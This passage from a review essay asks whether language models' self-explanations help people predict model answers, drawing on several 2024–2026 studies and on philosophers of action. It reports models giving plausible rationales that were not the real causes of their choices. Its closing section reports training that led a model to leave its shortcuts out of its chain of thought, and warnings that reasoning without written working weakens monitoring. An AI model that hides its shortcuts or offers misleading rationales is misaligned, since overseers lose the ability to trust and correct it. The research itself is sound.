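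The comparison is inexact because the models were given explanations from three language models across a large set of questions, whereas the people read only GPT-4's explanations of 50 answers. The models could also decline to make a prediction when the information seemed insufficient, so some of their gain may come from making predictions more often.

The starting scores explain part of the gap. On follow-ups with added facts, the weaker model started at 40.5%, the stronger one at 62.7%, and people at 76%. People could use common sense to work out some of what the models had to learn from the explanation. But people gained almost nothing even on the follow-ups that language models wrote, where they started near 50% and had plenty of room to improve.

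Without an explanation, the model judges often predicted that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Explanations helped most clearly by reducing this tendency. When the first answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, explanations made both judges 20 to 30 points less likely to predict a repeat.

Model judges are useful substitutes for people only if they make similar predictions. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Random guessing would match on half of these yes-or-no questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found a closer match when it asked what answer an explanation implied. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between one person and another. A model may therefore be a reasonable judge of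 what a text implies, but a poor guide to how much the text will improve a person's predictions.

### Explanations that give no reasons

In June 2026, Hong and Roth directly compared attributions and self-explanations, using GPT-5 mini rather than human participants to make the predictions. They studied three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5 mini received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to the other.

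One of the questions was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805 (Arthur Woolf). An attribution method found the sentence and the word in the passage that most influenced the model's answer, and a template turned these into explanations. The table shows the gain in exact matches, meaning predictions that give the model's answer word for word apart from minor differences in format. Each range covers the three models.

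| Explanation | What it contained for the Woolf question | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The passage gives 1805 for Woolf's patent, not 1804 | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | The full sentence about Woolf's work in 1804 and 1805 | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Sentence and word together | The same sentence, with "Arthur" picked out | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | The passage links Woolf to the patent | 2.8 to 4.5 |
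| Sentence rewritten by another model | The model relied on the fact that Woolf patented the engine in 1805 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | "Arthur" | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The result for sentences counts against the claim that an explanation needs a rationale. The sentence about Woolf contains no goal and no account of why the model's answer makes sense. Yet such sentences improved prediction three to five times as much as post-hoc explanations, which are meant to justify the answer.

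But the sentence may have helped simply because it gave the predictor facts from the passage. The prompts that Hong and Roth published for GPT-5 mini contain the questions and the model's answer, but not the passage, so the predictor could not otherwise see those facts. For example, if the follow-up asks what Woolf did in 1804, the full sentence contains the answer. The rewritten version leaves out 1804, and rewriting removed most of the gain.

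A check with random sentences complicates this account. For Llama-3, the most influential sentence raised exact matches by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence from the same passage. Hong and Roth conclude that the attribution method picks out something important about the model. However, many questions in this dataset are deliberate near-copies of other questions about the passage, so the sentence that answers one may often be relevant to the other, regardless of how the model uses it.

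Two other tests give reason for caution. When Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain from attributed sentences for Llama-3 fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, though the gain from chains of thought was still 17.9. They also trained a small student model to imitate each of the three models. During the test, the student saw the passage but no explanations. Training it on sentence attributions changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. The attributed sentences therefore made almost no difference to a predictor that had the passage, although they helped one that lacked it.

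The experiment shows that text without a rationale can improve predictions of a model's answers. It is weaker evidence that such text improves understanding of the model.

### Borrowed chains of thought

Hong and Roth also tested whether the large gains from chains of thought depended on the chain coming from the model that GPT-5 mini was trying to predict. They gave GPT-5 mini one model's chain of thought and had it predict another model's answers. The table again shows gains in exact matches.

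| Whose chain of thought | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's own chain of thought was the best guide to its answers, but chains of thought from the other two models provided, on average, 87% to 94% of the same gain. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something the models share, such as the contents of the passage and a sensible way to answer questions about it.

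Mayne and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in a different setting. They tested 18 language models, including the leading ones at the start of 2026, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the pairs came from tables of real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and the rest were moral dilemmas. For example, a model might read a patient's description, judge whether the patient had heart disease and explain its judgement. Five other language models then tried to predict, with and without the explanation, how that model would judge a second patient who differed from the first in at most two respects.

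Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalised gain, which is the share of errors removed, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always chose the model's most common answer to each question would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%.

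Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (for Claude models, from 30.2% to 28.0%). They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from other families still gave about nine tenths of the benefit.

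This suggests that a stated reason often works like Dennett's intentional stance. An observer who knows what a problem calls for can predict the answer of any competent system without knowing much about that system. The explanation would then help by making clear what the problem calls for, and it could improve predictions even when it comes from a model with no access to the one it explains.

The benefit of explanations also varied by subject, with an average normalised gain of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. This may be because a diagnosis of diabetes depends on a few measurements that an explanation can easily list, while a principle for choosing whom to save allows more exceptions. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. One such case was the dilemma in which GPT-5.2 abandoned its principle of inaction.

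### Predictors that already know the task

If much of an explanation's value comes from what it conveys about the task, a predictor that already knows the task will gain little. Poché and colleagues found little gain when the predictors were models that could often guess a classifier's answers from the class names alone. They gave these models examples with three types of explanation: word attributions, rationales, and descriptions of the concepts the classifier used internally.

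The explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the four predictors, by amounts that varied considerably with the setting, but made those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, worse. On one set of film reviews, the predictors almost always gave the true label, with or without explanations. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier usually made their predictions worse.

Even a misleading explanation made little difference in a test with a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described its concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another used words such as "Professor" and "Ph.D.", although these words counted against that class. The average score was 0.712 with either method.

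Researchers can hide the class names, so the predictor must choose between labels such as "Class_1" and "Class_2". Poché and colleagues found that this creates a new shortcut. The best explanation only revealed which label meant "surgeon", although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

A small gain in such a test can occur because the explanation is uninformative, or because the predictor solves the task itself and makes little use of a good explanation. Poché and colleagues do not claim that the predictors ignored the explanations altogether. Gains were clearest when the task was hard, as with sorting comments into closely related emotions such as anger and annoyance. The predictors were all fairly small and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might use explanations better. A separate small model, not the classifiers, produced the rationales, which limits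 what the study can show about a system's own reasons.

The same problem can arise with people. Hase and Bansal balanced the model's correct and incorrect predictions, but this does not fully prevent the problem if people can also guess the model's mistakes.

### Behaviour that the task does not explain

Models also do things that their task gives them no reason to do. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of examples, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. In one, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code that included the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number. The call randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually answered that the range was 2 to 9.

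To find the cause, another language model edited the user's message and measured how the answers changed. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original message. When the two parameters were renamed "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it was wrong about 57% of the time. Gemma had evidently relied on what the names suggested, although it often worked through the arithmetic correctly first.

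Someone who knows this cause can predict that "highest" and "lowest" would probably mislead Gemma too, but if they knew only that Gemma was trying to explain the code correctly, they would predict no mistake. The causal explanation gives the better prediction in this case, and Gemma had no rationale for the mistake that could be added to it.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether models could explain their own odd behaviour well enough to help others predict it. Five model predictors, ranging from weak to very strong, read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any predictor beyond what it could learn from the conversation. The researchers contrast this with the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, and suggest that differences between the tasks may explain it. A model that sorts patients by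 a few listed features is behaving much as its task requires, unlike one that misreads a function because of its parameter names.

One model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its chain of thought, the model justified this choice by saying the show had been a big hit. A reader who accepted this reason would expect the model to choose the show wherever it appeared in the list. But when the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

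Even after the models were trained on the causes that investigators had found, their explanations helped only the weaker predictors and made the stronger ones less accurate. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, so a predictor that could already read the conversation well did better without them.

The researchers also trained two models to directly predict the effects of edits on their own answers and on each other's. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so this experiment showed no sign of the small advantage in self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported.

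Tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve predictions either. Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictors three, including sparse autoencoders like those in the audit of the recipe model. In audits of that kind, training has given the model an unusual objective, which can show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. In this study, the causes of the odd behaviours, such as a parameter name or a position in a list, were already part of the conversation.

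One of the tools describes a model's activity in ordinary language. For edits that changed a behaviour, its descriptions usually covered both the behaviour and what the edit targeted, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor could see what the model was representing, but had to guess which part of it affected the behaviour.

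## Whether a stated reason must be true to help

The model that always chose *Phineas and Ferb* from the top of the list said the show was a big hit, which is a sensible reason to choose it. But the model rarely chose the show from the bottom of the list, so the show's position mattered much more than its success. Researchers disagree about whether a reason like this can aid understanding. Some think a rationale helps because it makes sense of a behaviour in terms people already know, while others think it helps only if it reports what actually produced the behaviour.

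Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose a job involves some driving, and a manager turns down an applicant who has no driving licence. The manager has a good reason to do so, but dislikes the applicant's accent and would have turned them down for it even if they had a licence.

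The missing licence makes the decision look appropriate from the manager's point of view, which is what Dray required of a rational explanation. Davidson, arguing against Dray among others, thought that a reason must also have caused the action to explain it.

The difference matters for prediction. Someone who believes the manager's stated reason will expect the applicant to get the job after passing a driving test, while someone who knows about the accent won't. Similarly, a language model that gives a good reason for an answer it reached in some other way can lead readers to mispredict its other answers. The reason fits the answer it accompanies, so readers can discover the problem only by looking at other cases.

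### A false story that teaches a true rule

The discredited story that bacteria "eat" glucose shows how a false explanation can help. Clancey points out that the analogy with larger organisms eating food makes it easy to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis.

The story is less helpful in cases the rule does not settle. On the usual modern account, inflammation interferes with glucose moving from the blood into the fluid, while the brain and white blood cells use more glucose than normal. The glucose level in the fluid also depends on the level in the blood, and is roughly 60% as high in a healthy person. Students who rely on the story could therefore make at least three mistakes.

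- A patient with diabetes has 300 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood and 90 in the spinal fluid. A level of 90 would be ample in a healthy person, so a student may conclude that nothing is eating the glucose. But it is only 30% of the blood level, which suggests bacterial meningitis.
- A patient with very low blood sugar has little glucose in the fluid either. The student may suspect bacteria when there is no infection.
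- A patient has meningitis from mumps. Viruses do not eat, so the student expects normal glucose, but mumps sometimes lowers it.

A false explanation can also lead to the right answer by luck. Clancey presents low glucose as a sign of bacterial rather than fungal meningitis, but fungal meningitis often lowers glucose too. A student who reasons that fungi also need food would correctly guess that fungal meningitis can lower glucose.

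So believing the story does no harm to a student who only has to recall the rule, but the story is not enough for some tasks that require applying the rule to new cases. To interpret an unusual patient, for example, a student needs to know where the glucose comes from.

### True of the subject or true of the system

An explanation of a system's answer can be true or false about the subject matter, and also about how the system reached the answer. The story about glucose is false about the body. The justification of the tetracycline rule is true about the body but false as an account of how MYCIN reached its advice, because MYCIN had no information about teeth. Which kind of truth matters depends on what the reader wants to do.

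| The reader's aim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Remember a rule | The rule itself |
| Judge whether an answer is right | What the explanation states about the subject |
| Predict the system's other answers | The stated reason fits how the system behaves in those cases |
| Correct the system | The stated reason is among the causes of its behaviour |

The two views are closest when the aim is prediction. A reason can support correct predictions without being the cause, as long as the system behaves as if it were. That is probably why one model's explanations helped to predict another model's answers almost as well as the second model's own explanations did. But such predictions fail when the reason and the cause would lead to different behavior, as happens when a gardener removes the robot's hedge.

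### Sarkar's argument against self-explanations

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues for the more radical view that language models cannot report the causes of their answers at all. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. A language model produces an answer by predicting one piece of text after another.
2. When a user asks for an explanation, the model does the same thing again, predicting text that would suit the request.
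3. An account of how the model reached its answer would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data or the model's internal activity.
4. The model has no access to these facts while it writes the explanation.
5. The explanation therefore cannot reflect them.

Sarkar calls the resulting text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. This is true even when a prompt asks for the answer and the explanation together, as in "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer". The reply may be more coherent, but its explanation is still predicted text.

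The fourth step is too strong. Most language models are transformers, which can draw on the internal activity they computed for earlier words when they write later ones. Some information about how the model reached its answer is therefore available to it. Experiments by Mayne and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues give conflicting results on whether the model uses that information.

Even if the fourth step were true, the conclusion would not follow. A driver who doesn't remember braking can still work out that they braked because the light was red. Similarly, a model could infer the true reason for its answer from the question and the answer. And when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the written reasoning can be one of the causes of the answer.

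Sarkar's argument shows that a model's self-explanation is not a direct report of how the model works. It deserves no more trust than the model's other statements until someone tests it.

To illustrate the danger, Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. This is a good example of misplaced trust, but not of a failed self-explanation, because the lawyer was asking about the law. Even a perfect account of how ChatGPT predicted the text would have been a poor substitute for searching the databases.

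Sarkar does not think users usually need to know the mechanism. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula mainly needs to know what the formula does and whether it is correct. Sarkar therefore recommends that a chatbot asked to explain itself first say that it cannot, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Those arguments could prompt the user to think critically, even though they do not show how the model reached the answer.

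### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that self-explanations can be highly plausible and highly "actionable" even when their faithfulness is questionable. An actionable explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor.

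They argue that researchers should ask for both faithfulness and usefulness, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This is in tension with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how a model reached its conclusion. A doctor who checks the evidence against the patient's records can safely act on a good argument, even if the model reached the diagnosis another way.

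The requirement makes more sense for auditing a model's decisions, another use they mention. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bank's model turns down loan applicants because of their sex. The model's explanation cites an applicant's low income, and the income is low. That could be a good argument for refusing the loan, but a biased model could give the same explanation, so the regulator needs to know the reason the model acted on.

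Establishing that reason is difficult. Researchers often test an explanation by changing the part of the input it mentions and checking whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong with language models:

- The same model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.
- Removing a comma can change its answer, so a change of answer does not prove that the altered words mattered for the stated reason.
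- A model may continue to label a text positive or negative after researchers remove all the words that express feeling, because it falls back on what it already knows.

Repeating each test many times and comparing relevant changes with irrelevant ones would deal with the first two problems. The third is harder to interpret, because if the answer stays the same without the words cited in the explanation, either the explanation was wrong or the model had more than one sufficient reason.

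Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring an explanation's usefulness by whether people who receive it make more accurate decisions, have more appropriate confidence, or need less time than people who receive none. They ran no experiments. Their focus on performance is sensible because people's impressions of how much an explanation helped them are unreliable.

### Feeling informed by true explanations

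Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations create an illusion of explanatory depth. Participants played private lenders on an online platform where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. Coloured cells showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%.

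Forty people took part with a researcher present, and another 107 took part alone online. They explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the model worked, and then answered eight questions about its predictions. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The online group also rated it before seeing any explanations.

| When people rated their understanding | With a researcher | Online |
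|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The group with a researcher averaged 2.85 correct answers on the eight questions and the online group averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The online group's ratings rose when the group saw the explanations but ended lower than they started. Writing an account of the model lowered ratings significantly only in the group with a researcher, whose members spent longer on it.

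Some people may have lowered their final rating because they were disappointed with their score, but the scores were low enough to justify the lower ratings. The study cannot show how much the explanations taught people, because everyone who answered the questions had already seen the explanations.

These explanations were accurate, in that the amounts they displayed added up to the model's prediction for each borrower. They still misled people because the effect of one fact depended on the others, which was hard to see from individual cases. Participants made up stories to fill the gaps. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, thought this made no sense, and missed the influence of another fact about the borrowers. An accurate account of one decision therefore does not guarantee an accurate idea of how the system behaves in general.

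### Fluent narratives about electricity

Putting such numbers into words may not solve the problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a program that predicted a French household's weekly electricity consumption. Two language models turned the feature attributions for each prediction into a short narrative. Similar narratives had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and clarity in earlier tests.

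The same two language models then acted as judges, standing in for readers without technical expertise. They attempted several tasks with and without the narratives, and had the underlying data in both cases.

| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong a prediction was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
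| Estimate the error for a new week after studying five others | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable prediction | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable prediction | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. To create unreliable predictions, Lukassen and colleagues falsified the household's past consumption, making it too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The narratives faithfully described how these figures led to the prediction, which made a prediction based on bad data look reasonable. They also made the judges more inclined to call any prediction reliable. The judges' accuracy across all predictions fell from 62.5% to 56.7%.

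A narrative can thus describe the model accurately and still mislead someone about the world. To notice the problem, a reader had to know that households use more electricity for heating in winter, and compare this with the data.

The second experiment also included narratives written for the wrong week. With these, the judges were right 45.8% of the time, about as often as with the correct narratives. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having text to read raised the judges' confidence, whatever the text said.

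The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. The rise in confidence was significant for the correct narratives (p = .002) but narrowly missed significance for the wrong ones (p = .051). In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the same data did not significantly raise confidence. The comparison also does not show that truth is unimportant, because the correct narratives did not improve accuracy, which left no benefit that could be lost by making them wrong. A better test would replace true explanations with false ones on a task where the true ones help.

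Also, a language model produced the judges' confidence scores, so the scores may not reflect how sure a person would feel. The volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers are better evidence of how sure people feel, and their confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

### Reasons that persuade

Rationales may be especially persuasive. L. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson tested this in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert System Advice* (1995). They showed 20 practising auditors a simulated expert system's conclusions, with traces, justifications and strategic explanations much like those Clancey and Southwick distinguished. Justifications increased the auditors' belief in the conclusions the most.

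Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, not understanding. An auditor should accept a correct conclusion more readily after learning a good reason for it, so persuasion is not a fault in itself. It becomes a fault when the explanation is equally persuasive for a wrong conclusion. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

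In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady describe how a reader who trusts a false explanation of a model comes away with a wrong idea of how the model works. A sceptical reader avoids this mistake but learns nothing about the model. An accurate explanation can also fail if it conflicts with the reader's expectations and the reader makes up a more comfortable account instead.

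Scepticism is therefore a useful defence, but people have little reason to doubt a sensible rationale. Someone told that the robot stopped because it might meet hidden cyclists is unlikely to look for a reflector, whereas "The left sensor picked up a reflector" sounds odd enough to make people ask more questions.

### Whether true reasons will stay available

Training can make the reasons in a language model's chain of thought less complete, though people who want the model's real reasons often start there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that did not put this pressure on the reasoning, mentions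 of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

Models may also need to write less down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Wang, Low and colleagues' research at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), also links better base models, the versions that exist before later stages of training, to better reasoning without a chain of thought.

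This problem does not affect design rationales, because engineers can explain why they built a system regardless of what the system writes. To learn the reasons a model acts on, people may have to rely more on changing its situation and watching what it does. They can do that without any written reasoning, but they have to think of the right change to make, and nobody would think to cover the reflector with mud unless they already suspected that it mattered.
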